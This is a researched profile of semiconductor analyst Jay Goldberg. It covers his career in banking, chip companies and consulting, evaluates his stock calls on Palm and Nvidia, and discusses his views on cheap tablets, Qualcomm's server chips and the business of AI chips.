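# Jay Goldberg: a career in chip strategy, consulting and stock research

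## Goldberg's career in outline, his years in China, and how stock research works

Jay Goldberg is an American semiconductor analyst at Seaport Research Partners, a firm that sells stock research to professional investors. He became widely known in 2025 as the only Wall Street analyst advising clients to sell shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of chips for artificial intelligence. Sternlicht (2025) reported this in May in *The only analyst on Wall Street who has a ‘sell’ on Nvidia*. He was still alone in October, when McIntyre (2025), in *Nvidia Will Fall Apart, According to This Analyst*, cited a Bloomberg count of 73 buy ratings, six holds and Goldberg's one sell. He may no longer be the only one, because in early November 2026 FN2's *Analyst Consensus*, a data page, listed three bearish ratings among 77 on Nvidia.

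Goldberg made the Nvidia call late in a career on several sides of the chip business. A California native, he took a BA in Chinese history at the University of California, Berkeley, lived in China for about a decade, and then earned an MBA at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. He worked in investment banking and as a research analyst at Deutsche Bank before joining chip companies, first Peregrine Semiconductor, which designed radio chips, and then Qualcomm. He later founded a consultancy, D2D Advisory, and then returned to stock research at Seaport. This order comes from his biography at The Wall Street Transcript, a publisher of interviews with analysts and executives. A speaker biography for the Embedded Vision Summit, a technology conference, gives the same order up to D2D. Neither biography gives dates for the jobs.

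### Jay and Jonathan

The dates have to come from other documents, several of which concern a "Jonathan Goldberg", who is the same man. The clearest link is an August 2024 interview with the Swiss publication The Market NZZ, *China’s Massive Build-out of Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity is Scary*, which says Jonathan Goldberg founded D2D Advisory, is a partner at the venture capital firm Snowcloud Capital, and lived in China for around ten years. Both biographies name D2D as Jay Goldberg's firm, and the host of the February 2023 Business Breakdowns podcast episode *Qualcomm* introduced "Jay Goldberg" as a partner at Snowcloud.

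Older documents fit as well. In The Wall Street Transcript's *Wireless Semi Growth & Demand Drivers* (2010), a Jonathan Goldberg of Deutsche Bank listed the chip companies he followed: Skyworks and Atheros, with Qualcomm and Cavium shared with a colleague. Jay Goldberg's biography has him covering wireless and networking companies at the same bank. A results announcement from Peregrine Semiconductor (2014) names Jonathan Goldberg as Senior Director of Corporate Development, which is half of the title that Jay Goldberg's conference biography gives for his time there. (The "Jay" in the same announcement is the chief financial officer, Jay Biskupski.)

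According to his biography, Jay Goldberg took part in over 20 initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, and wrote a book about them. In *A Practical Guide to IPO's*, published under the first name Jonathan, Goldberg (2015) recalled almost two dozen IPOs from his time as a research analyst.

The two first names don't appear together in any of these documents, but enough employers, titles and events match to settle the identification. Other mentions still need care because the name is common. The catalog page for the 78-page IPO guide, for example, lists 47 books by its author, almost certainly the work of several people with the same name.

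### The dates

The best evidence about Goldberg's career before 2010 is a short author's note at the end of an article of his that VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran in September 2012. (The month follows from his mention of Amazon's Kindle launch the week before.) The article was about a $45 tablet he had bought in Shenzhen. According to the note, he had worked with technology companies for ten years, which means he started in about 2002, and had lived and worked in China for almost ten years before that. The dates of his time in China are less certain because the note doesn't mention his MBA. If he took a two-year degree before the ten years with technology companies, he was in China from about 1990 to 2000; if he took it during them, he was there from about 1992 to 2002.

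The dates of his time at Peregrine are also uncertain. A notice from Nasdaq (2012), dated 26 November, does not include him among the company's investor contacts, but by February 2014 he is first on the list. He probably joined between those dates, although absence from one contact list is thin evidence. Zonebourse's *Jonathan Goldberg*, a page from a French-language financial data service, gives two end dates, 28 April 2014 for his role as investor relations contact and 1 January 2015 for a role in public communications. The second date may be a placeholder, since it is a public holiday.

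| Stage | Date | Status and basis |
|---|---|---|
| BA in Chinese history, UC Berkeley | About 1990–1992 | Inferred from the 2012 author's note |
| China | About 1990–1992 to 2000–2002 | Inferred from the same note |
| MBA, Chicago Booth | Between about 2000 and 2004 | Inferred from the same note |
| Investment banking | After the MBA | Unknown: neither employer nor years |
| Deutsche Bank | In post August 2010 | Documented by The Wall Street Transcript; start unknown |
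| | Left between September 2012 and February 2014 | Inferred, if Deutsche Bank is the unnamed "investment bank" of the 2012 note |
| Peregrine Semiconductor | In post 3 February 2014 | Documented by Peregrine Semiconductor |
| | Arrived after November 2012; left in 2014 or at the start of 2015 | Inferred from Nasdaq and Zonebourse |
| Qualcomm | Between Peregrine and D2D Advisory | Order documented, years unknown |
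| D2D Advisory | Consultant by 1 February 2023 | Documented by Business Breakdowns |
| | Founder of D2D by August 2024 | Documented by the NZZ interview; founding date unknown |
| Seaport Research Partners | In post 28 May 2025 | Documented by Sternlicht |
| | Joined after August 2024 | Inferred from the NZZ interview |

### The China years

Goldberg's biographies differ slightly on how long he stayed in China. The Wall Street Transcript and VentureBeat both have "almost 10 years", the NZZ interview has around ten, and the Embedded Vision Summit has "over ten years". The larger gap is that none of them gives an employer, a city or a job. VentureBeat's note shows that he worked there as well as lived there, but it places his work with technology companies after China, so he may not have spent that decade in the electronics industry.

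His later dealings with China are easier to trace than what he did there in the 1990s. In the 2012 article he wrote that he went every four or five months to visit corporate headquarters in Beijing and Shanghai. He set aside a day on each trip for Hua Qiang Road North, Shenzhen's electronics shopping district, where he asked about prices in Mandarin he called "a bit rusty". By then he had been writing about cheap Chinese devices for several years. He gave the 2024 NZZ interview after a business trip of several weeks, and his first newsletters at Seaport included an account of another trip to Asia. The first-hand knowledge of Chinese electronics in his published work comes from these later visits and from contacts in the supply chain.

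### What an analyst sells

At both Deutsche Bank and Seaport, Goldberg produced sell-side research, which consists of reports on companies and their shares that a bank or brokerage writes for its investor clients. Those clients are mostly institutions, such as pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds. They pay through commissions on the trades they place with the broker, or through a separate fee for the research. When Goldberg moved to Seaport, he told his newsletter readers in *D2D Cont'd* that he was "back on the sell-side". He would continue a weekly letter on chips and computing, but his posts on finance and stocks would be behind Seaport's paywall, for institutional clients only. Outsiders therefore learn of his stock recommendations mainly from press reports and data services, which tend to give his rating but little of his reasoning.

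The verdict has two parts, a rating and a price target. A rating is the analyst's published opinion of a share, usually buy, hold (or neutral) or sell. A price target is the share price the analyst expects within a stated period, commonly a year. Publishing the first rating and target on a company is called initiating coverage. *Jay Goldberg*, a page on the analyst-tracking site Stock Analysis, records that Goldberg initiated coverage of both Apple and the router maker Netgear at buy on 1 October 2025. His $310 target for Apple was 11% above the market price shown on the page, and his $40 target for Netgear was 63% above. A reader who saw only the ratings would not have known that he expected a modest rise in Apple's shares and a very large one in Netgear's.

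A rating and a price target can also change separately. Benzinga's *Jay Goldberg* records that he cut Qualcomm from neutral to sell on 16 March 2026 and left his target at $100. A rating depends on how the expected price compares with today's price, and often on what else an investor could buy, so it can change while the target stays the same. Research firms also define their ratings differently. Some use "buy" for a share they expect to return more than a fixed percentage, and others for one they expect to beat its sector.

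### Scoring a call

Suppose an analyst rates a chip company's stock a sell at $100 a share, with a target of $80. A year later the stock trades at $110, while comparable chip stocks have risen by 40%. Whether the call was good depends on whether it is judged against the target price or against the gains in comparable stocks.

The sell recommendation failed when measured by absolute return, because a client who sold missed a gain of 10% and one who bet on a fall lost money. It succeeded when measured by return against peers, because a client who moved the money into the comparable shares finished 30 percentage points better off. It did worst when measured by distance from the target, because the price rose instead of falling and ended $30 above the target, an error of more than a third of the target.

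For an analyst who covers one industry, comparing a share with its peers is the better test of how well the analyst chooses between companies, because it removes the effect of a boom or slump that moves them all. But a sell rating with a target below the market price is also a forecast that the share will fall. If the share rises, that forecast was wrong, however well its rivals did.

Published scores for Goldberg's stock calls differ so widely that a single score is not a reliable guide. In June 2026, *Jay Goldberg*, from the tracking service 13Foresight, listed 11 of his 15 calls as profitable, a success rate of 73%, with an average return of 50.8%, or 42.1% against a benchmark. Stock Analysis gave him a success rate of 44.44%, an average return of 0.23% and a rank of 3,453 among 5,105 analysts, on a page whose newest listed ratings date from October 2025.

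Some of that gap must come from the different dates and sets of calls, but the small number of ratings explains more of it. Stock Analysis lists 16 ratings in total, but a score of 44.44% is impossible with 16. It fits four successes out of nine, and one more success among those nine would have put him above half. 13Foresight says its returns are for positions held for a year, yet it shows a "1-Yr Return" for a Texas Instruments rating dated 24 May 2026, less than four weeks before the date on the list. Neither score is a sound basis for judging him. A fair test has to assess each call separately and state the starting price, the period and the comparison used.

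### Why so few analysts say sell

Sell ratings are rare across the market. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, a weekly report from the data company FactSet, counted 12,924 ratings on S&P 500 companies in early September 2026, of which 59.2% were buys, 35.9% holds and 4.9% sells. In *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, Butters (2026) reported that the sell share was also 4.9% in June, compared with a five-year average of 5.6%. Technology companies had the highest share of buy ratings of any sector, at 69%.

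The usual explanations are commercial. Many banks that publish research also want to arrange share sales and mergers for the companies their analysts cover. Analysts depend on those companies for meetings with executives, which a sell rating can put at risk. Most institutional clients buy shares and hold them, so any of them can act on a buy rating, while a sell rating is mainly useful to those who already own the stock. An analyst with doubts can choose a hold rating or quietly drop coverage. A non-commercial reason is that share prices have risen over most long periods, which makes a sell rating harder to get right. The price targets behind the September ratings implied that the S&P 500 would rise 19.3% over the following twelve months.

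Goldberg issues sell ratings far more often than most analysts. 13Foresight counted 14 buys, 11 holds and eight sells from him, so roughly a quarter of his ratings were sells. The sample is small and it is unclear how the service counts ratings, but the gap from 4.9% is wide enough to suggest that his sell rating on Nvidia was not an isolated case.

### The other two sides of the trade

Between his spells as an analyst, Goldberg worked in investor relations and corporate development at Peregrine, a listed company. Investor relations staff answer questions from shareholders and analysts about results and make the company's case, within the legal limits on disclosure. Corporate development handles acquisitions, partnerships and investments. The announcement with Goldberg's name at the top was hard to defend because quarterly revenue had fallen to $43.3 million from $63.0 million a year earlier.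 An analyst who has worked in investor relations knows how a company prepares its account of a bad quarter, but he may also sympathize with the company more than his clients would like.

Goldberg's consulting firm, D2D Advisory, offered companies advice on strategy, raising capital and mergers. A consultant of this kind answers to the client and usually gives advice in private, so outsiders cannot judge it as they can an analyst's ratings, which are dated and published under the analyst's name. The consultant also has a stake in the health of the industry he comments on, as Goldberg acknowledged in the NZZ interview while he was still running D2D. Asked whether the technology giants' heavy spending on AI computing would pay off, he replied that, as someone who worked in and around chip companies, "I love to see those numbers", but he then questioned the return on the money.

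## Analyst at Deutsche Bank: the Palm ratings and the $45 tablet

At Deutsche Bank, Goldberg covered phone makers and wireless chip companies such as Skyworks. His calls on the phone maker Palm are the best documented of that period, because technology sites reported them as they came out and a 2010 takeover set a final price for the shares.

Palm pioneered the handheld computer in the 1990s but was struggling by 2007. That summer Engadget, a technology news site, reported Goldberg's finding that software bugs would delay the Foleo, a small laptop-like companion to Palm's phones. He learned this from "a round of checks", which for an analyst usually means calling suppliers, phone carriers and shops to find out what a company is ordering and shipping. Palm denied any delay, then cancelled the product in September. Goldberg was therefore at the bank by 2007, three years before his interview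 with The Wall Street Transcript. He told Barron's, a financial weekly, "There's something wrong with the company", and called for new software and designs.

### From sell to buy

In January 2009, Palm unveiled the Pre, a touchscreen phone, and webOS, an operating system that could run several apps at once, which the iPhone could not do at the time. The unveiling lifted Palm's shares from $3.30 the day before to $7.14 a week later, according to Asymco's blog post *Palm*.

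Goldberg still had a sell rating on Palm when that jump began. He upgraded the stock to hold just after the trade show and to buy on 24 February, when he also raised his price target from $6 to $10, according to *Deutsche Bank Upgrades PALM Stock to Buy with $10 Target Price* (Latham, 2009). The shares had closed at $7.55 the day before, well above his old target.

He gave three reasons. Palm looked able to ship the Pre on time, and he had found carriers interested in it at a trade fair in Barcelona. He also thought Palm had fallen so far that "even a modest success could generate significant earnings leverage". Earnings leverage here means that once sales cover the fixed cost of developing a phone, most of the margin on each further sale becomes profit. A month later he raised the target to $12 and suggested that the Pre might ship before its 30 June deadline, McIntyre reported in *Deutsche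 Bank Says Palm (PALM) Will Hit $12*.

Goldberg was right on these practical points. Palm launched the phone on time. Later in 2009, a rumor spread that Verizon, a large American carrier, would not sell it. Goldberg called the rumor "off base", and Verizon began selling Palm's phones early in 2010.

Palm was struggling to attract customers. It sold 810,000 phones in the quarter to late August 2009 and 573,000 in the next, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palm Inc. teeters instead of soars* (2010), although it had raised its spending on sales and marketing by 64% in a year.

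### The takeover note of February 2010

Goldberg's most optimistic Palm call came after those two quarters. Andrew reported in *Thanks to webOS, Palm ripe for sale, claims analyst* that the shares had jumped 7.1% to $11.29 the previous day on a note from Goldberg. The article is undated, but Shread (2010) reported in *Palm Leads Rally Ahead of Cisco's Results* that Palm rose 7% on a Tuesday (2 February 2010) after Deutsche Bank called it a possible takeover target.

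In the note, Goldberg forecast that Palm would sell 7.3 million handsets in 2010 and 11.3 million in 2011. He called webOS a "scarce resource" whose value would become clearer as more people used it, and thought its app store might overtake those of BlackBerry and Android by the end of the year. He argued that a buyer could bring Palm's phones to new carriers and distributors, but would not say who the buyer might be. He repeated his buy rating and raised his price target from $19 to $20, 77% above the shares' closing price.

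The sales forecast required Palm to sell about 1.8 million phones a quarter, more than three times what it had sold in its last reported quarter. Credit Suisse had been nearly as hopeful in June 2009, when it raised its price target to $18, then the highest on Wall Street (*Palm (NASDAQ:PALM): CSFB raises tgt to $18*, Notablecalls, 2009). The Pre had only just gone on sale then. Goldberg, by contrast, had already seen two quarters of disappointing sales and was presumably counting on Verizon to increase sales.

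The forecast failed 23 days later, on 25 February, when Palm warned that quarterly revenue would be $300 million to $320 million. Analysts had expected about $425 million. The shares closed that day at $6.53 (Latham, 2010, *Palm Issues Revenue Warning*), 42% below their price after Goldberg's note. Analysts quoted in International Business Times' *Palm cuts revenue outlook on weak phone sales* disagreed about the cause. Some blamed Verizon for promoting Motorola's Droid instead, while Lawrence Harris of CL King blamed the phones' small screens and keyboards in a market moving to larger displays.

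The full results in March exposed a weakness in Goldberg's method. Palm had shipped 960,000 phones during the quarter, but customers had bought only 408,000, and the rest were piling up with carriers. Goldberg's checks had worked well for launch dates and carrier agreements, but they were a poor guide to demand. Supplier orders show how many phones a company is having built and shipped, and that number can rise for a while as sales to the public fall.

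By 19 March Goldberg had cut his rating on Palm to hold. According to *Ahead of the Bell* (2010), a market report, he warned clients that poor sales at Sprint and Verizon had put off other carriers, but cautioned against "getting overly negative". He thought Palm might "eke along in survival mode" until sales improved if it spent less cash. Shaw Wu of Kaufman Bros., another brokerage, cut Palm to sell the same day and said it would have to find a buyer or raise money.

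### What HP paid

Within six weeks, on 28 April, the computer maker HP announced that it would buy Palm for $1.2 billion. It completed the purchase on 1 July, paying $5.70 a share in cash (HP, 2010). The table compares that price with the share price at each of Goldberg's calls and excludes dealing costs. The first and last rows are hold ratings, which are not advice to buy, so they show only what happened to someone who already owned the shares.

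| Goldberg's call | Share price | Gain or loss at $5.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to hold, January 2009 | Between $3.30 and $7.14 | Between +73% and −20% |
| Hold to buy, target $10, 24 February 2009 | $7.55 (previous close) | −25% |
| Buy repeated, target $20, 2 February 2010 | $11.29 (close that day) | −50% |
| Hold repeated, 19 March 2010 | $4.78 (before the market opened) | +19% |

Goldberg's first buy call looks better if clients could choose when to sell. The shares passed both the $10 and the $12 targets during 2009, and on the day of the takeover note a client who had bought at $7.55 still had a 50% gain. On 24 February 2010, a year after the upgrade, the gain was 7%, which the revenue warning erased the next day. Goldberg had picked a reasonable time to buy, but he kept raising his target as the shares rose and gave his clients no reason to sell near the top.

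A weak market can't excuse the later call either. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Palm's shares lost more than half their value between the Pre's launch and mid-March 2010, while Apple's rose nearly 50% and those of Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, fell 11%.

Goldberg was right that a larger company would buy Palm, and about the reason. In Fortune's *Q&A* (2010), HP's strategy chief agreed that the company would build its mobile strategy on webOS, saying "this is about the webOS" and the tools for building apps. Palm's advisers began with 24 possible buyers, according to Daly in *HP*, a series of posts on technology mergers. HP first offered $4.75 a share and raised its offer to $5.70 only after another company bid $5.50.

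The prediction was not new, though. webOShelp's *RBC backs webOS, Pre growth, acquisition talk for Palm* noted that an RBC analyst had called Palm an attractive acquisition target in early 2009, at perhaps $15 to $16 a share. Wu objected that year, in International Business Times' *Deal chatter engulfs Palm, but price tag high*, that Palm's price was the main obstacle to any deal. A deal came only after the price had collapsed, which supported his view.

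Goldberg was wrong to treat the likelihood of a takeover as support for a $20 target. His own note acknowledged that the value of webOS to a buyer depended on people using it and developers writing for it. Both depended on Palm meeting its sales forecast, and when sales failed, the takeover price fell too. HP stopped making webOS phones and tablets in August 2011. Palm's shareholders may have been lucky that the company was sold. Daly pointed out in *What would Palm be worth today?* that Research In Motion, which had stayed independent, lost 80% of its market value after the Palm sale.

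### The tablet from Shenzhen

Two years later Goldberg drew a much broader conclusion from another kind of check, buying the product himself. His article *Hardware is dead*, which VentureBeat published in September 2012, began with a trip to Shenzhen that July, where he hoped to find a tablet for $150. A procurement consultant sent him to a mall with hundreds of stalls that sold only tablets. He picked a stall at random, and the owner asked 300 yuan, or about $45, before any haggling. Goldberg, who had thought the screen alone would cost more, had to ask twice.

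The tablet had a 7-inch touchscreen, Wi-Fi, a front camera and 4 gigabytes of memory, and it ran a full version of Google's Android 4.0 operating system. Neither the box nor the device carried a brand. When people in the industry asked Goldberg who had made it, he usually answered "Who cares?", which was the starting point of his argument.

All Winner, a Chinese chip maker little known abroad, published a reference design, a complete plan for a device built around its chip. Any contract manufacturer could download the plan and assemble tablets to order, with no engineering team or brand of its own. Since many factories could build the same thing, they could compete only on price and speed. Goldberg heard quotes of $35 apiece for an order of 20,000 and turnaround times of 40 days. His contacts expected 20 million to 40 million such tablets to ship that year. He reasoned that at those prices,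 the company selling the device would make almost no profit on it and would have to earn its money from something else.

Amazon already worked this way, selling the Kindle at no profit and making money on books and films. Goldberg expected retailers such as Walmart to follow, and banks and insurers to give tablets away with their own apps installed. He saw a precedent in personal computers, where HP and Dell had come to earn most of their money from online services that paid for a place on new machines, and from suppliers' marketing funds. Brands and control of distribution had protected them for a time, but he called these "minor barriers" and expected the new tablets to remove them.

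He made an exception for Apple, because it sold its software, its brand and freedom from technical trouble along with the device, and people would pay $400 or more for the combination. He also expected component suppliers to gain if they had an innovative chip or very low costs. He named Broadcom, Qualcomm and Skyworks, whose Wi-Fi and radio parts would sell in larger numbers even if some of their biggest customers shrank. The author's note did not mention that he had covered two of the three at Deutsche Bank.

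### The objections

Readers attacked the argument within days. ze_jua (2012) opened a discussion on the technology site Slashdot, *Hardware Is Dead*, in which one commenter, who sold home electronics to clients willing to pay $23,000 for a television, thought Goldberg had overlooked the market for expensive goods. Another pointed out that firms make a living from porcelain cups and plastic toys that cost far less than $45. A product with a low price can still be profitable if its costs are lower. This is a good objection to the article's wording but a weaker one to its reasoning, which rests on how easily rivals can copy the product. A third commenter worried that once most buyers settle for the cheapest version, anything slightly better loses its economies of scale and becomes very expensive.

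The blogger Dave Farquhar was less hostile. Asked whether hardware was dead, he answered "Not necessarily", but he was content with an $89 tablet he could replace in two years. He compared it to the Commodore 64, an obsolete home computer that still sold a million units a year at around $100 in 1990 and 1991. In his comparison, cheap and expensive machines coexist for years because they serve different buyers.

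The $45 price was also questionable evidence. Goldberg admitted he was "not quite sure" how the tablet came to have Google's app store and services. If its maker had skipped license fees, $45 understated what a company selling openly in America would have to charge. A week after his return, he found a similar unbranded tablet for $79 at Fry's, an American electronics chain. He took this as proof that the process had begun, though the price was 75% higher than what he had paid in Shenzhen.

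### What happened to the profits

His forecast about retailers came true slowly. In 2019, seven years after the article, Walmart launched three Android tablets under its own brand, according to Slashdot's *Walmart Debuts Three Sub-$100 Tablets With Google Services*. The cheapest had an 8-inch screen and cost $64, still too much to give away with a checking account.

The larger claim, that no one could make money selling hardware, is hard to test because it makes an exception for Apple. If every profitable device maker is said to be selling something besides hardware, no company's profits can disprove the claim. Apple's net income rose from about $42 billion in fiscal 2012 to about $53 billion in fiscal 2015, which is consistent with both the article and the objections to it.

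Samsung is the better test because it used the same Android software as the Shenzhen assemblers and had no content business like Amazon's. Its main advantages were its brand, its distribution and its own components. Its mobile division still raised its operating profit from about 19 trillion won in 2012 to a record 25 trillion, well over $20 billion, in 2013, so the barriers that Goldberg dismissed as minor were worth a great deal. In 2014 the division's profit fell to about 15 trillion won, partly because Chinese rivals were selling good phones for less. Goldberg had identified a real pressure on prices, but it reduced Samsung's profits without eliminating them.

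His forecast for component suppliers was more accurate, though for a different reason from the one he gave. Skyworks roughly doubled its annual revenue between fiscal 2012 and fiscal 2015, from $1.6 billion to $3.3 billion, and its net income rose from about $200 million to about $800 million. Much of that growth came from expensive smartphones, which needed more radio parts as carriers added frequency bands, and little of it came from $45 tablets. Qualcomm's net income rose from about $6 billion in fiscal 2012 to $8 billion in 2014, then fell to about $5 billion in 2015. But sales at Peregrine Semiconductor, another supplier of radio parts, were falling by early 2014, when Goldberg worked there.

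## Peregrine, Qualcomm, D2D Advisory and Digits to Dollars

When Goldberg left Deutsche Bank, he joined Peregrine Semiconductor, a small competitor of Skyworks. The San Diego company, which Ron Reedy, Rory Moore and Mark Burgener founded in 1990, was fabless, meaning that it designed chips and paid others to manufacture them. Its best-known products were radio-frequency switches, which connect a phone's antenna to whichever radio circuit the phone needs. Zonebourse also lists attenuators, which weaken a signal by a set amount, and tunable capacitors, which can adjust an antenna to different frequencies.

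Much of Peregrine's business went through one customer, the Japanese component maker Murata, which built the switches into smartphone modules. Murata bought the company in December 2014 for $12.50 a share, or about $471 million, and later renamed it pSemi. Investors who paid $14 a share in Peregrine's August 2012 IPO and held until the sale lost money. Goldberg's role in the sale, if any, is unknown. Acquisitions are part of corporate development, but his investor relations role ended four months before Murata announced its offer, and he may have left the company by then.

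According to his Embedded Vision Summit biography, Goldberg gave Peregrine and Qualcomm strategic guidance as they entered new markets, and led work on partnerships and fundraising. The biography doesn't separate his work at the two companies or name any deals.

### Server chips at Qualcomm

Goldberg was Senior Director of Strategy at Qualcomm and worked in its data center group, according to The Wall Street Transcript. The group was trying to enter a market in which Intel had a 96% share, as Higginbotham reported in *Qualcomm Forms Joint Venture In China to Take on Intel* (2016).

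Intel's server processors used x86, a set of basic instructions that only Intel and AMD built into chips on any scale. Phones used a rival set from Arm, a British company that licenses its technology to other chip designers. Qualcomm had years of experience making Arm processors run fast on a phone battery, and low power use also matters to data centers, which spend heavily on electricity. Server chips also sell for far more than phone chips. Trefis' *Why The New Centriq Server Processor Is Important To Qualcomm* (2017) compared the $1,995 price of Qualcomm's new server chip with phone chipsets that often cost under $50.

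Qualcomm showed a 24-core trial version of its server chip in October 2015. The following August it moved the work into a subsidiary and named the chip Centriq (Burt, 2016, *Qualcomm Names Upcoming Server Family Centriq*). The finished chip went on sale in November 2017. Its top version had 48 cores and a 120-watt power rating (AnandTech, *Qualcomm Launches 48-core Centriq for $1995*).

Earlier Arm server chips had mostly failed because they could not match Intel's performance, as Merritt explained in *Qualcomm Details ARM Server SoCs* (2017). Centriq looked more competitive. At the launch, Arm reported that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other websites, could serve twice as many requests per watt with Centriq. But Arm had an interest in that result, and Cloudflare's workload of many small, independent requests suits a chip with many cores.

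Qualcomm gave up on Centriq by mid-June 2018, seven months after the launch, according to CNX Software's *Qualcomm Centriq ArmServer SoCs Are Truly Dead with the Closure of HuaXinTong*. Layoffs that year cut the data center unit from nearly 1,000 people to about 50 (TechNode's *Joint venture shuts down as Qualcomm's China server chip effort fails*, 2019). The immediate reason was probably to save money. Qualcomm had spent the winter fighting a hostile takeover bid from Broadcom and had promised shareholders $1 billion in cost cuts, and the server unit had high expenses and few known customers.

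The idea itself was sound. In November 2018 Amazon began renting out servers that ran on Graviton, its own Arm processor. Amazon had an advantage over Qualcomm because it could put the chip straight into its own data centers. Qualcomm has since returned to the market with a roadmap for a server processor called the C1000 and a business in custom chips, each designed for one customer's workload (xpu.pub's *BWR 15*, 2026).

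Goldberg later told Jiwei, a Chinese semiconductor news service, that Qualcomm had moved the core team behind Snapdragon, its phone processor, to another product and then cancelled that product, after which the team left. He did not name the product, but it was almost certainly Centriq, since Trefis had reported that Qualcomm was moving Snapdragon engineers to server chips. The interview is undated, but he says Apple launched the M3 chip the previous month, so it probably dates from November 2023.

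By Goldberg's account, Qualcomm had no strong processor team from 2017 to 2019, while Apple's phone chips improved every year. The best Snapdragon fell two years behind, and phone makers such as Oppo felt they had to design their own processors. This is a harsh judgment on his own group's project, and he did not discuss his part in it. Qualcomm rebuilt the team by buying Nuvia, a startup founded by former Apple chip executives, for $1.4 billion. Goldberg expected Nuvia's first results in 2024, and laptops with its processor cores went on sale that June.

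### The Guizhou venture

Jiwei's introduction says that Goldberg helped Qualcomm negotiate with a local government body to set up a joint venture, but does not name the venture. It was most likely Huaxintong Semiconductor (HXT), which Qualcomm and the government of Guizhou, a poor province in southwestern China, announced in January 2016. HXT was to make server chips, and the head of Goldberg's group spoke for Qualcomm at the announcement. The match is not certain, because Qualcomm formed other Chinese ventures in those years. The interview credits Goldberg only with helping in the negotiations.

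Guizhou owned 55% of HXT and a Qualcomm subsidiary owned 45%. Higginbotham put HXT's initial value at 1.85 billion yuan, about $280 million. HXT was to start by selling Qualcomm's own server chips, then adapt the design for Chinese cloud companies, and finally develop a new chip with Qualcomm's engineers. China appealed to Qualcomm because Chinese cloud companies did not yet own huge data centers full of Intel equipment. Qualcomm had also spent 2015 in disputes with Chinese phone makers over license fees, and the head of the data center group said that any "halo effect" on Qualcomm's other business in China would be welcome.

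The partners eventually planned to invest 4.4 billion yuan, according to TechNode. They had put in $570 million by August 2018, Reuters reported in *Qualcomm's joint venture with Chinese province to shut down* (2019). That November, HXT announced mass production of its first processor, the StarDragon 4800. CNX Software described the chip as reportedly a customized version of Centriq, a product Qualcomm had already abandoned. In April 2019, HXT's executives told staff that the company would close by the end of the month.

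In *Qualcomm's China Venture Shows Risks of Beijing's Tech Ambition*, Tilley, Ma and Osawa treated the stalled venture as a possible warning against letting bureaucrats pick technology winners. But Guizhou's chosen partner, Qualcomm, had then left the business. Stewart Randall, a consultant in Shanghai, told TechNode that Qualcomm's retreat had probably made the province less confident in its investment. HXT depended on Qualcomm's technology and could hardly have developed a successor alone.

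### Adviser and investor

In September 2022, Business Breakdowns' *AMD* (2022) introduced Goldberg as a consultant at D2D Advisory and a partner at Snowcloud Capital. D2D's founding date is unknown. The firm advised on strategy, fundraising and acquisitions and offered financial planning. Its name matches the initials of his blog, Digits to Dollars.

His conference biography says he has helped companies raise over $1 billion. The figure appears to cover his whole career, and the biography lists no companies or amounts. If it includes the 20-odd IPOs he took part in, they would only need to average $50 million each, so the total could come entirely from his years in banking and research. An analyst also has a limited role in an IPO, forecasting the company's results and explaining its business to investors while the bank's dealmakers run the sale. D2D advised clients on fundraising, and his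 guide to IPOs covered one form of it.

Wendell Brooks, a former head of Intel's venture capital arm, founded Snowcloud Capital to invest in young companies that combine chips with software, according to SuperScout's *Snowcloud Capital*. ONE's *Snowcloud Capital*, a page in a Spanish government directory of startups and investors, lists a 2021 launch and a staff of two to ten. As a partner at Snowcloud, Goldberg also had a financial interest in chip startups.

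### Blog, podcast and interviews

On Digits to Dollars, Goldberg writes about the business of chips and computing. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Latest Trends in AI Semiconductors*, which presents a May 2024 interview with him, describes the range of his writing as "from China to chiplets". (Chiplets are small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package instead of making a single large one.)

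He also co-hosts *The Circuit*, a podcast about the semiconductor business, with Ben Bajarin, chief executive of the research firm Creative Strategies. It began in 2022 and had reached 195 episodes by 23 November 2026. Most episodes cover the week's company results and product launches. Guests have included the head of Intel's products business in April 2025 and a senior Micron executive in May 2026. By then, Goldberg was again publishing ratings on chip stocks.

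In one episode, Bajarin and Goldberg discussed OpenAI's plan to make its own chips. The episode probably dates from February 2024, since Goldberg mentions a new Reuters report on Nvidia's custom chip business. He suspected the plan was partly "some form of public negotiation". He imagined OpenAI asking Nvidia for chips, being quoted $11 billion with no firm delivery date, and threatening to design its own. OpenAI announced a custom chip with Broadcom in October 2025, so the plan was more than a bargaining tactic, although it may also have helped OpenAI negotiate.

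Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed Goldberg three times. They discussed Intel and the chip industry in January 2021 (Stratechery's *January 2021*, 2021) and Nvidia, Arm and Intel a year later (Stratechery's *Arm*). Thompson's summary of the third interview, in August 2022, mentions Nvidia's "perfect storm", the importance of software compared with chip design, and Goldberg's optimism about Arm in the data center. The interview took place just after Nvidia warned of a steep fall in gaming chip sales and three months before ChatGPT's release. Goldberg's optimism about Arm proved justified, as Microsoft and Google both announced their own Arm server processors within two years.

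His forecasts in the Jiwei interview had mixed results. He thought Apple would depend on Qualcomm's modems, the chips that connect a phone to the mobile network, until at least 2026. He argued that Apple had not even mastered Wi-Fi, which is simpler. Apple introduced its own modem in one iPhone in February 2025 and its own Wi-Fi chip that September, though it kept Qualcomm's modems in its most expensive phones that year. He was closer on Arm, which he expected to earn more by selling customers larger parts of a finished design. By March 2026 Arm was selling complete processors. He based his argument on Arm earning about 12 cents a chip, but the totals he gave, $2 billion from 30 billion chips, work out at about 7 cents.

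### Three kinds of AI

In the August 2024 NZZ interview, *China’s Massive Build-out of Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity is Scary*, Goldberg said he tried to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" because it reminded him of science fiction, whereas the existing technology was "just linear algebra". He divided the subject into three categories.

Goldberg used "AI as magic" to mean artificial general intelligence, or computers that can think and learn like humans. He set it aside because he did not expect it soon and thought it would change everything so radically that there was no point in worrying about it yet. This is a defensible rule for choosing chip stocks, since nobody knows what a share would be worth in such a world. It is less useful for judging demand for chips, which can grow enormously if AI takes over large parts of people's jobs, even if it doesn't match humans at everything.

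"AI as a feature" meant improving something a company already does. Goldberg's example was Meta, which said AI had improved its matching of ads to users by 10%. He called this a boring headline but said the improvement was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A few software companies had reported cutting the cost of serving customers by 5% to 10%. Most of the uses he had seen were of this kind, and he thought they were significant together.

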